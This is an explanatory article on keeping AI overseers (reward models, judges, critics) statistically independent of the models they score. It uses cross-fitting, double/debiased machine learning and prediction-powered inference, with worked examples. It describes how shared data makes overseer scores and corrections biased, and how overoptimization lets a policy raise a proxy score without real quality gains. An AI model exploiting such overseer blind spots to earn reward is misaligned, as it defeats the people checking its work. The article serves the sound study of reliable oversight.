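# Data Independence Between an AI Overseer and the Model It Corrects

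## What it means for an overseer and a model to share data

Developers now use AI models to help train and test other models. In the simplest arrangement, one model, the policy, responds to prompts, and another, the overseer, scores or corrects those responses. This works only to the extent that the overseer's mistakes differ from the policy's. If a teacher and a pupil both learned long division from the same faulty answer key, the teacher will mark the pupil's answers correct even where the key is wrong.

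An obvious way to keep an overseer from sharing a model's errors is to train the two on different data. In statistics, a correction can fail when it comes from the same data as the estimate it corrects, and statisticians use a standard procedure called cross-fitting to keep the two apart. But an AI overseer also needs to know what kind of work the model produces, and one trained on separate data might judge that work badly. A rule against sharing data therefore needs to be tested separately for each kind of sharing.

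### Where overseers enter training

The best-known setting for an overseer is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimization. The process starts from a language model that has already been pretrained, meaning trained on a very large collection of text to continue it. Developers usually then tune the model on sample questions and answers so that it responds to an instruction instead of merely continuing it.

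The next step is feedback collection, in which the model produces two or more responses to the same prompt and people say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model learns from these comparisons. It is a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r. As Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual version converts the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer response A to response B:

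P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Fitting adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the responses that people chose get high probabilities.

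Policy training then puts the reward model to work. The policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No person needs to look at these responses. That is the attraction of the method and also its weak point, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and has seen a limited range of text. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

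training reward = r − β × (log-probability under the current policy − log-probability under the starting model)

The bracket, averaged over the policy's responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' outputs differ. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely training can change it to raise the score.

Some algorithms add a critic, a model that predicts the reward to expect. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the response earns 0.9, training credits the response with the surplus of 0.3; a response that earns 0.5 counts against itself, even though its reward is positive. The critic learns from the policy's own attempts, and its targets move as the policy changes. (Researchers also use the word "critic" for models that write criticism in prose. Those are closer to judges.)

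A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, usually by following instructions in a prompt. Developers can use its verdicts in place of human comparisons to train a reward model, use them directly as the reward, or use them to evaluate a finished model. Judges appeal to developers largely because they cost less than human raters. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more in 2026, while feedback from a language model costs less than a cent.

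Correction models return a changed response instead of a score. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, uses a similar step in which a model drafts a response, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and training continues on the revisions. Corrections can also be arithmetic. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a policy's answers, and a human check on a sample shows that the judge's pass rate is five points too high. Subtracting five points gives 75%. The adjustment is a correction term, an average of observed errors added to a model's prediction to remove its bias.

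### Overfitting, sample splitting and cross-fitting

A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training examples along with the pattern that would hold for new ones. For example, suppose ten responses each have a human rating from 1 to 10, and a deliberately crude model memorizes every rating in its training data and predicts their average for any new response. If the model is trained on all ten responses and then predicts those same ten ratings, it makes no errors. This is an in-sample score, so it doesn't measure how well the model would predict the rating of an eleventh response.

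Sample splitting means fitting the model on one part of the data and using it only on another. For example, we can divide the ten responses at random into two groups of five, called folds. A model fitted on fold B has not used the ratings in fold A, so its errors on fold A measure how well it predicts ratings it wasn't fitted to. Cross-fitting then swaps the roles, so that each fold is used once for fitting and once for scoring.

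| Fold to score | Human ratings | Prediction from the other fold | Errors (rating minus prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 6 | −4, −2, −1, 0, 2 |
| B | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | −2, 0, 1, 2, 4 |

Each of the ten responses now has an out-of-fold score, which comes from a model that was not trained on that response's rating. The typical error is 1.8 points, compared with zero in-sample. Using five folds instead of two would let each model train on eight responses and score the other two, but would require fitting five models.

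The difference matters most when something else has to learn from the errors. In this example, all ten in-sample errors are zero, so a correction learned from them would change nothing. *DR-Learners for Generalizing CATEs from a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), a paper on estimating treatment effects, gives as a reason for cross-fitting that in-sample errors may be too small to supply the intended correction.

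A nuisance model is one that statisticians must estimate in order to estimate something else. For example, an economist who wants to know how pay affects the speed at which workers take up online jobs must also model how the type of task affects that speed. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term overfitting bias, or own-observation bias, for the distortion that arises when the nuisance model's errors depend on the same observations used in the final estimate. *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024) calls this double-dipping. An older way to avoid the problem is to limit the complexity of the nuisance model, but this can rule out the flexible models that make machine learning useful. Cross-fitting needs no such limit and has already been used in AI evaluation. *Doubly-Robust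 LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) includes a cross-fitted procedure for estimating average ratings.

For this procedure, Ahrens and colleagues assume independent observations. When data come in groups, such as repeated measurements of one person, they keep each group in a single fold. Preference data also come in groups. The 36 comparisons from one InstructGPT ranking all concern the same prompt, and Lambert notes that a reward model overfits if developers simply shuffle such comparisons into the dataset. By the same reasoning, splitting comparisons at random would put near-copies on both sides, so a split meant to secure independence would have to keep all comparisons for a prompt on the same side.

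Splitting the data also cannot remove what all its parts have in common. If the person who rated the ten responses always added two points for length, both fold A and fold B contain that habit. The out-of-fold errors would look normal and would not reveal it.

### What an overseer and a policy can share

"Sharing data" covers several different arrangements, and an overseer can be independent of the policy in one respect and entangled with it in another.

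- They share labelled examples when the same human comparisons, ratings or answers go into fitting both of them, or into both fitting the overseer and correcting it.
- They share prompts when the overseer learned from the same questions that the policy trains on, even if the responses and labels differ.
- They share the policy's outputs when the overseer learned from responses that the policy wrote; if these come from the current policy, and not from another model or an earlier version, they are on-policy data.
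- They share weights when one network does both jobs, or when the overseer began as a copy of the policy.
- They share pretraining or a model family when they are separate models that learned from much the same text, or that come from the same developer or base design.
- The overseer has sight of the answer when it reads the policy's response before settling on an answer of its own.

Seeing the answer is the least familiar of these because it concerns the moment of judging, not the training data. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, distinguishes a judge that rates a candidate answer on sight from one that must first commit to its own answer, possibly with the candidate still in view. Zhou's criterion is whether the judge's own answer depends on the candidate.

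Ordinary RLHF involves several kinds of sharing. According to Lambert, the reward model usually starts from the same instruction-tuned model as the policy, so the two share their early weights and all their pretraining. In the framework of Casper and colleagues, people compare responses from the model about to be trained. It is often hard to find out whether the prompts overlap. Lambert reports about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for its policy training, and adds that OpenAI did not document any reuse between stages. Complete separation would therefore depart from normal practice, and would be expensive if it meant pretraining a second model.

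### Three failures that look alike

An overseer might give a high score to a bad response for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. The score alone does not show which reason applies.

The overseer may have overfitted to particular examples. For example, a labeller might mistakenly mark the worse of two responses as better. A reward model that memorizes this pair will repeat the mistake, and if the policy learned from the same pair, the overseer will approve the mistake that the policy copied. A gap between scores on the training examples and scores on new examples of the same kind is a sign of overfitting. Developers commonly train reward models for a single pass through the data to limit overfitting, and sample splitting directly targets it.

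Distribution shift is a difference between the data an overseer learned from and the data it has to score. An overseer may do very well on held-out examples that resemble its training data, yet score the policy's current responses poorly because they do not. Policy training tends to produce this shift, since every update changes what the policy writes, and the drift penalty is partly meant to limit it. Splitting the old comparisons in half does not help, because both halves predate the current responses. The natural remedy is to collect labels on those responses, which means the overseer and the policy share more data. Casper and colleagues say that feedback should ideally cover examples similar to those the model will receive in use, with extra weight on the ones that are difficult for the reward model.

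Correlated errors are mistakes that two models tend to make on the same items, even if they trained on separate data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) defines them for judges by marking each item 1 if a judge's verdict differs from a trusted label and 0 if it matches, then correlating two judges' marks across items. If two judges each err on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of items. If they always err on the same items, both will be wrong on 10%, and the second judge's agreement adds no information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Both measures are meant to distinguish shared error from shared accuracy, since two good models will agree most of the time because they are both right.

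Hossain and colleagues list pretraining data, post-training procedures, evaluation templates and systematic blind spots among the things that judges can share. Casper and colleagues point out that human annotators' mistakes can also be correlated, for instance when the instructions push all of them towards evasive answers. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from AI models has low noise and high bias. An overfitted model memorizes noise, and testing it on a fresh sample exposes this. Splitting the data doesn't reveal a bias that every sample shares. Detecting that bias requires an outside source of truth, such as trusted labels from people who do not share it.

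All three failures can contribute to overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the overseer's score after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting because the policy really does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right goal. This distinction is useful, but it describes only the policy. Lambert also lists overfitting in the reward model as a possible source of overoptimization, so finding overoptimization in a run does not show what was wrong with the overseer.

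Different forms of sharing may cause different failures. Shared labels seem the likely cause of overfitting, and shared pretraining the likely cause of correlated errors. Training an overseer on the policy's own outputs might cause one problem while fixing another. Testing this requires changing one form of sharing, holding the others fixed as far as possible, and checking whether the error goes away.

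## A treatment effect estimated with an overfitted model

An ordinary regression is a good way to test the effect of shared data, because a statistician can change whether two models share data and keep everything else the same. We can also calculate the resulting error by hand.

Suppose a government wants to know how much a training programme raises wages. Workers with more schooling may attend more of the training, and they would earn more even without it, so a plain comparison would credit the programme with some of the effect of schooling. An analyst therefore has to model the effect of workers' backgrounds first. That is a nuisance model, and if it is a flexible machine learning model it can overfit. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, describe the problem with two equations:

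Y = θD + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

In the training example, the symbols have these meanings:

- Y is a worker's hourly wage in dollars.
- D is the number of weeks of training the worker attended.
- X is the worker's background, such as age, schooling and previous job.
- θ is the number of dollars that each week of training adds to the wage, which is what the government wants to know.
- g(X) is the part of the wage that comes from background.
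- m(X) is the number of weeks that workers with this background attend on average.
- U is everything else that affects the wage, such as luck in finding an employer. It averages zero for every combination of background and training.
- V is the worker's departure from m(X). If workers with a certain background attend three weeks on average and one of them attends five, that worker's V is 2. V averages zero for every background.

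V is the useful part of the data. Workers with the same background but different V had different amounts of training for reasons unrelated to background, so differences in their wages reveal the effect of the programme. (This assumes that X includes everything that affects both training and wages. If motivation affects both and is missing from X, nothing below will help.)

The analyst doesn't know g or m and has to estimate them. A hat marks an estimate, so ĝ is the fitted version of g. Estimating g and m can bias the estimate of θ in two ways, and only one comes from sharing data.

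### Regularization bias and Neyman orthogonality

A model with many inputs needs a constraint, such as a penalty on large coefficients, or it will fit noise. The constraint also moves the model's estimates away from the true values, which causes regularization bias. This bias can occur even when ĝ is estimated on data from a separate group of workers.

The simplest way to estimate θ is to subtract ĝ from each wage and relate what remains to training:

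θ̂ = Σ D_i (Y_i − ĝ(X_i)) / Σ D_i²

Suppose that each week of training adds $1 to wages and that half the workers are graduates. Graduates attend three weeks on average, the others attend one, and V has a variance of 1. Graduates earn $4 more because of their background, but the penalty shrinks the difference in ĝ to $3. The remaining dollar stays in the graduates' leftover wages. Since graduates also train more, part of that dollar is counted as an effect of training, and the estimate is $1.25 per week instead of $1.

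More data would make ĝ more accurate, but Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that the errors of such models usually shrink more slowly than 1/√n, the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks. The bias eventually becomes large compared with the standard error, so confidence intervals miss the true effect.

The cure is to predict training as well as wages, and to use only the part of training that background does not predict, V̂_i = D_i − m̂(X_i):

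θ̌ = Σ V̂_i (Y_i − ĝ(X_i)) / Σ V̂_i D_i

If m̂ is correct, V̂ averages zero among graduates, so multiplying it by the missing dollar gives positive and negative values that cancel out. If m̂ is also wrong, predicting 2.8 weeks for graduates instead of 3, the estimate is about 1.08. Halving the errors in both models reduces this bias from 0.08 to 0.02, but only halves the simple estimator's bias, from 0.25 to 0.125.

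This insensitivity to small errors is Neyman orthogonality, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959. To define it we need the score, which is an expression whose average is zero at the true θ. Here it is (Y − θD − g(X)) × (D − m(X)), and the estimator is the value of θ that makes its sample average zero. A score is Neyman orthogonal if the derivative of its average with respect to the nuisance models is zero at the truth. To check this, add an error λΔg to g and an error λΔm to m, where λ sets the size of both errors. Writing E for a population average, the score at the true θ becomes:

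E[(U − λΔg)(V − λΔm)] = E[UV] − λE[UΔm] − λE[VΔg] + λ²E[ΔgΔm]

The first two terms on the right are zero because U averages zero whatever the worker's background and training. The third is zero because V averages zero for every background. Only the λ² term remains, so the derivative at λ = 0 is zero. The same check on the simple estimator leaves −λE[DΔg], which is generally not zero because D does not average zero.

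Since the remaining error is a product of the two models' errors, neither model has to be very accurate. Roughly, it is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 workers, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while 1/√n is 0.01.

Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which a random forest, an average of many decision trees, learns g. The true g is a smooth function of a few variables, so it should be easy to learn. The simple estimates are still well above the true effect, while the orthogonal estimates from the same simulated data are centred close to it.

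### Overfitting bias and the term that cross-fitting removes

An orthogonal score does not protect against a ĝ that has memorized the workers it is used on. To isolate this problem, suppose m̂ is exactly right. Substituting the equation for Y into the formula for θ̌ gives:

√n(θ̌ − θ) = [(1/√n) Σ V_i U_i − (1/√n) Σ V_i (ĝ(X_i) − g(X_i))] / [(1/n) Σ V_i D_i]

Multiplying by √n keeps ordinary sampling error at a constant size as the sample grows, so any other term has to shrink to zero on this scale for the usual confidence interval to be valid. The sum of V_i U_i is ordinary sampling error. The trouble comes from the other sum:

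(1/√n) Σ V_i (ĝ(X_i) − g(X_i))

Suppose ĝ is estimated from a separate group of workers. Once that group is fixed, ĝ is a fixed function, and its error for worker i depends only on that worker's background. V_i averages zero for every background, so the product of V_i and that error also averages zero, as does the sum of these products. The variance of the sum is about the average squared error of ĝ times the variance of V. If ĝ is typically off by 0.1 and V has a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.1, which shrinks as ĝ improves. The proof works however complicated the model is, as long as ĝ gets closer to g.

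Now suppose that ĝ was fitted to data from the same workers. Its error for worker i depends on that worker's own wage, which depends on V_i through the effect of training. The two factors in each product are therefore related, so the products may not average to zero.

For example, suppose ĝ overfits by absorbing a fifth of each worker's own deviation from g:

ĝ(X_i) = g(X_i) + 0.2 × (Y_i − g(X_i))

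Subtracting ĝ from the wage leaves 0.8 × (Y_i − g(X_i)), which is 0.8 × (θD_i + U_i). Putting this into the formula gives an estimate of 0.8θ plus sampling error. A true effect of 1 is therefore estimated as 0.8 at any sample size. If U and V both have a variance of 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.96 with 100 workers, and from about 0.78 to 0.82 with 10,000. Collecting more data makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. (A critic that learned from the same attempts it scores can shrink its own errors in much the same way.)

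Absorbing a fifth of each deviation, whatever the sample size, is severe overfitting, and a good model would overfit less as the data grew. Chernozhukov and colleagues use a milder version in which the absorbed share is 1/N^(1/2−ε), where N is the sample size and ε is a small positive number. This ĝ is excellent by ordinary standards, since it approaches g almost as fast as a correctly specified simple model would, but the bias it causes in the estimated treatment effect still grows relative to the standard error. If ε is a quarter, ĝ absorbs a tenth of each deviation with 10,000 workers, and the bias is about ten standard errors. With a million workers it absorbs only 3%, but the bias is more than thirty standard errors.

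Their simulation uses the orthogonal estimator and changes only whether fitting the model and estimating the effect share data. When both steps use the full sample, the estimates shift markedly below the true effect. Two-fold cross-fitting removes the shift and leaves the spread roughly the same.

### The K-fold algorithm

The full method, double/debiased machine learning (DML), combines an orthogonal score with cross-fitting. With 1,000 workers and five folds, it works as follows:

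1. Divide the workers at random into five folds of 200.
2. Set aside one fold and fit ĝ and m̂ on the other 800 workers.
3. For each worker in the fold set aside, calculate V̂_i = D_i − m̂(X_i) and the leftover wage Y_i − ĝ(X_i).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every worker has both numbers from models fitted without that worker.
5. Pool all 1,000 workers and calculate θ̌ = Σ V̂_i (Y_i − ĝ(X_i)) / Σ V̂_i D_i.
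6. Calculate the standard error as √(Σ V̂_i² ê_i²) / |Σ V̂_i D_i|, where ê_i is the leftover wage minus θ̌D_i.

The standard error formula is the one an analyst would use if g and m were known. Instead of step 5, the analyst can estimate θ in each fold and average the five results. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally prefer pooling because it makes the denominator more stable. They also found that four or five folds worked better than two in a variety of examples. More folds leave more data for fitting the nuisance models, which tends to be the harder task.

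Fitting ĝ is slightly awkward because wages also include the unknown effect of training. A common alternative is to predict wages from background alone, subtract that prediction, and relate the leftover wages to the leftover training. This method, called partialling out, is also Neyman orthogonal.

Sample splitting is much older than DML. Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, traces its use in this kind of problem to work by Hasminskii and Ibragimov in 1978, and suggests that it first appealed because it simplified proofs. In 1982 Peter Bickel fit the nuisance model on a small share of the sample that shrank as the sample grew, and in 1986 Anton Schick extended the approach to two halves. Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that splitting is also a practical remedy for overfitting by machine learning models.

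Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, prove that the random division in step 1 usually still removes overfitting bias when observations are related, as they are when several comparisons concern one prompt, provided that the dependence is not too widespread. They distinguish this from cross-validation, which uses held-out data to measure a model's accuracy and gives a biased answer when related observations fall on both sides of the split. Their proof does not cover datasets that may contain perfectly correlated observations, so there is still good reason to keep duplicates in one fold, but less reason to keep every loosely related group together.

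### How much cross-fitting helps in simulations

Ahrens and colleagues' introduction to DML, which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, compares estimators with and without cross-fitting in two simulation designs. The important measure is coverage, the share of simulated datasets in which a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect. It should be close to 95%.

The first design uses instruments, which are variables that change the treatment and affect the outcome only through it, such as a randomly mailed invitation to a training programme. The analyst predicts the treatment from the instruments and uses the prediction to estimate the effect. The simulation has 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, only six of which influence the treatment. The true effect is zero, but an ordinary regression would give about 0.5 because hidden factors affect both treatment and outcome. With so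 many instruments, a model fitted on the full sample fits each person's own treatment too closely, including some of the variation that the hidden factors caused, and this pulls the estimate towards 0.5.

The second design is modeled on a study of whether eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, increases household wealth. It uses the backgrounds of 9,915 real households and simulates their eligibility and wealth, with a true average effect of about $6,889. The orthogonal estimator takes the outcome model's prediction of the effect and adds a weighted average of that model's errors as a correction. The other two estimators are not orthogonal. One uses only the outcome model, and the other uses only the eligibility model.

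| Design and estimator | Orthogonal score | Cross-fitting | Average error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, linear model | Yes | No | 0.323 | 0% |
| Instruments, linear model | Yes | Yes | −0.033 | 93.8% |
| Instruments, boosted trees | Yes | No | 0.374 | 0% |
| Instruments, boosted trees | Yes | Yes | −0.020 | 95.9% |
| 401(k), prediction plus correction | Yes | No | $142 | 91.1% |
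| 401(k), prediction plus correction | Yes | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| 401(k), outcome model only | No | No | $644 | 81.5% |
| 401(k), outcome model only | No | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| 401(k), eligibility model only | No | No | $747 | 85.3% |
| 401(k), eligibility model only | No | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |

In the instrument design, the results depended heavily on cross-fitting. Without it, none of 1,000 confidence intervals contained the true effect. The estimates clustered tightly around the wrong value, so an analyst could not have detected the error from their precision.

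The 401(k) results are less dramatic. Orthogonality accounts for most of the improvement, and cross-fitting does almost nothing for the estimators that aren't orthogonal. Without cross-fitting, the orthogonal estimator's bias was only about 2% of the true effect. Ahrens and colleagues report in a footnote that its coverage would have been 94.5% if they had used the actual spread of the estimates instead of the estimated standard errors. The main problem with sharing data here was therefore that it made the standard errors too small, as one would expect from in-sample errors.

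### When splitting is unnecessary

The older remedy is to limit the complexity of ĝ. The overfitting term cannot be larger than its value for the worst function that the fitting method might return, and if the set of possible functions is simple enough, even that function cannot follow each worker's V closely enough to matter. Donsker conditions are formal limits of this kind. According to Kennedy, they allow smooth models with a fixed number of parameters and functions with bounded slopes, but may rule out common methods such as random forests. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that they exclude even linear regression if the number of inputs grows with the sample size.

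Weaker limits on complexity can also be enough without splitting, but they are still stricter than the limits needed with splitting. In one instrumental variable problem that Chernozhukov and colleagues discuss, the proof without splitting requires the square of the number of relevant terms to be much smaller than the sample size. With splitting, only the number itself has to be much smaller. For a sample of 10,000, this means far fewer than 100 terms without splitting and far fewer than 10,000 with it.

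Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, limit how much any one observation can influence the fitted model, without limiting the model's complexity. Splitting is unnecessary if replacing one observation changes the relevant predictions by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Averaging many copies of a model, each fitted on a small random subsample, can meet this condition. With 10,000 observations and subsamples of 91, each observation appears in fewer than 1% of the subsamples, so the average can absorb less than 1% of that observation's noise.

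The simulations use a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts the outcome of the most similar observation in its data. With small subsamples and 50 observations, coverage was 91.7% without splitting and 86.6% with two-fold cross-fitting. With 1,000 observations, it was 94.6% and 92.2%. When each copy of the model used the full dataset, every observation was its own nearest neighbour, so the model memorized its data. Without splitting, every estimate was off by exactly 0.5 and coverage was zero. Cross-fitting kept the average error at or below 0.017, but coverage was still only about 80% to 84%.

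Subsamples of intermediate size gave the most surprising results. With 50 observations, each one appeared in about 70% of the subsamples, so the model memorized most of its noise. Yet the average error without splitting was only about 0.01, probably because Chen and colleagues used partialling out with the same kind of model for treatment and outcome. Both sets of leftovers then shrink by the same proportion, which cancels when one is divided by the other. In the wage example, only the leftover wages shrank. Whether memorization biases an estimate therefore depends on both how much the model has memorized and how the estimate uses the model's errors.

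Splitting also leaves each nuisance model less data to learn from, which matters most in small samples. In the two-fold version that Chen and colleagues tested, each model learns from half the data, so five folds would probably have narrowed the gap. The result also depends on how the data are divided. In a study of hospital admissions and medical spending, Ahrens and colleagues estimated one effect from 176 treated and 228 untreated observations. Their estimates ranged from $3,204 to $3,486 across five random divisions, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) recommends repeating the whole procedure with many divisions, reporting the mean or median estimate, and widening the standard error to reflect the variation.

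Sometimes there is little bias to remove. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) reports that on IHDP, a standard benchmark for treatment effects, cross-fitting raised coverage, but coverage was not detectably below 95% without it.

### Why large neural networks are a harder case

A large neural network that fits its training data closely may not be stable enough to make splitting unnecessary. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work proves stability for some models trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, but those results do not obviously extend to such a network. With 10,000 examples, the influence of any one example would have to be well below 1%, and a network that has memorized a mislabelled example gives a completely different answer on it than it would have given without training on it. Such a network can also represent far too many functions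 for a Donsker condition to be a safe assumption. In a simulation by Balkus and colleagues with neural networks as the nuisance models, the bias without cross-fitting did not shrink fast enough for valid confidence intervals.

A network can overfit a dataset it was not trained on. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. It takes the labelled rows of a new dataset as input and makes predictions without changing its weights. With 200 observations and no cross-fitting, its coverage was 66% in the simpler of two simulated designs. The paper attributes the poor coverage to memorized treatment labels. Keeping the training data separate did not protect against this, because the network could copy the labels from its input when it made predictions.

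The same study suggests that cross-fitting is not always necessary. With 5,000 observations in the harder design, TabPFN's bias was below 2% both with and without cross-fitting, and in some settings its coverage was close to 95% without it. But theory does not yet establish how much data is enough to skip cross-fitting with a network like this, so it is a sensible precaution when there is enough compute to fit the model a few more times.

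Even with cross-fitting, both nuisance models, ĝ and m̂, have to approach the truth quickly enough, and Ahrens and colleagues warn that the available guarantees often do not apply to machine learning methods with default settings. If the true function has many inputs and no simplifying structure, no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) rate. Kwon and Steiner (2026), in *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, found in simulations that even under conditions that favoured machine learning, it did not always beat conventional estimation.

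## Human labels used both to train an AI judge and to correct it

A developer estimating how often a policy's answers are acceptable is in much the same position as the economist studying wages. The pass rate is the quantity of interest, and the judge that helps estimate it is a nuisance model. Having people check every answer costs too much, so developers usually have the judge grade all the answers and use human labels on a small sample to correct the judge's average. This works if the judge was not trained on those labels. Training on them shrinks the correction, sometimes to zero.

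### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this compromise into a general method with valid confidence intervals. For a pass rate, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ (f(X_i) − Y_i)

- f is the judge's verdict on an output, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
- X̃_1 to X̃_N are the outputs that only the judge has graded.
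- X_1 to X_n are the outputs that people have labelled as well.
- Y_i is the human label, again 1 or 0.

The estimate is the judge's pass rate minus a correction, which is the amount by which the judge's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate on outputs labeled by both. Suppose a judge passes 75% of 10,000 fresh outputs. On another 400 outputs, the judge also passes 75%, but people pass only 60%. The correction is 15 points, so the estimated human pass rate on the 10,000 outputs is 60%.

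The estimate is unbiased if the judge is a fixed rule. The judge's pass rate over everything the policy might produce is p, and the true pass rate is θ. The fresh and labelled outputs come from the same policy, so the judge's expected pass rate is p on both. The expected correction is therefore p − θ, and subtracting it from p gives p − (p − θ) = θ.

This argument holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but it requires that the labelled outputs be a random sample of the same population as the fresh ones and that the judge not depend on the labels. *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists both conditions among the method's core assumptions.

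The judge's accuracy matters for precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance when verdicts and labels are pass or fail:

variance = p(1 − p)/N + (e − (p − θ)²)/n

Here e is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human disagree. In the example, a judge that passes 95% of good answers and 45% of bad ones passes 75% of outputs overall, and e is 21%. With 400 labels, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.3 percentage points, only slightly narrower than the ±4.8 points from the labels alone. A judge that passes 98% of good answers and 10% of bad ones would narrow the interval to ±2.4 points, which would take about 1,600 labels without a judge.

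A judge that flips a coin would widen the interval to 6.9 points, so using it would be worse than ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) guards against this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make the variance small. When that number is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

### How reused labels shrink the correction

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the judge on the 400 labelled outputs and then uses the same labels to correct it. For simplicity, suppose also that the judge still passes 75% of fresh outputs, although the tuning might improve it a little. On the 400 labelled outputs, the judge now passes 61% because it has memorized most of those labels.

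| Labels used for the correction | Judge, fresh outputs | Judge, labelled outputs | Humans, labelled outputs | Correction | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the judge | 75% | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 60% |
| Also used to tune the judge | 75% | 61% | 60% | 1 point | 74% |
| Memorized perfectly | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 75% |

The proof fails at the step that requires the judge's expected pass rate to be the same on both groups of outputs. The developer needs to know how much the judge overstates the pass rate on fresh outputs, but the correction measures the overstatement on outputs whose labels the judge has already learned. The 14-point difference between the two remains as error in the reported pass rate. If the judge fits those labels perfectly, the correction is zero, and the developer reports the judge's uncorrected pass rate despite having paid for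 400 human labels.

The confidence interval does not reflect this error. If the judge passes 61% where humans pass 60%, it may disagree with as few as four of the 400 labels. Putting e = 1% into the variance formula gives an interval of about 1.3 points either side of 74%, and the true rate is more than 20 standard errors away. Collecting more labels would not help if the judge could memorize those too.

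Song and colleagues combined real house prices with predictions made from satellite images. When they reused the predictor's training data for the final estimate, the intervals were too narrow and contained the true value less often than they should.

Labels can also be reused in less obvious ways than fine-tuning. A developer who writes 20 grading prompts and keeps the one with the smallest average error on the 400 labels has also fitted the judge to them. If all 20 prompts really overstate the pass rate by 15 points, and their mistakes fall on unrelated outputs, the chosen prompt will appear to overstate it by only about 11 points, and the developer will report a pass rate of 64%. Prompts for the same judge probably share many mistakes, which would reduce the effect. The answers to public benchmarks may also be in the judge's pretraining data, and a developer cannot hold them out afterwards.

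### Cross-prediction

The simplest remedy is to tune the judge on 200 of the labels and correct it with the other 200. The estimate is then unbiased, but the judge has less to learn from and the correction is noisier. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Cross-prediction-powered inference*, apply cross-fitting instead:

θ̂ = (1/KN) Σ_j Σ_i f_j(X̃_i) − (1/n) Σ_j Σ_(i in fold j) (f_j(X_i) − Y_i)

With 400 labels and K = 10 folds, the developer tunes ten copies of the judge, each on 360 labels. Copy f_j grades the 40 labelled outputs it was not tuned on and all 10,000 fresh outputs. The estimate is the ten copies' average verdict on the fresh outputs minus the average of the 400 out-of-fold errors. If each copy still passes 75% of outputs it was not tuned on, the correction is again 15 points.

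The earlier proof of unbiasedness applies to each copy separately. Each copy was trained on neither its own fold nor the fresh outputs, so its expected pass rate is the same on both. The confidence interval needs a further condition because the ten copies share most of their training labels, so their errors are not independent. Zrnic and Candès prove that the usual interval is valid if the copies' predictions settle quickly enough around their expected values as the sample grows.

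The proof also relies on using the same copies for both averages. *MEC* (2026), a paper on estimating averages from partly labelled data, describes a version that allows a single model, fitted to all the labels, to grade the fresh outputs instead. That model could overstate the pass rate by slightly more or less than the ten copies do, so the correction no longer matches its error exactly.

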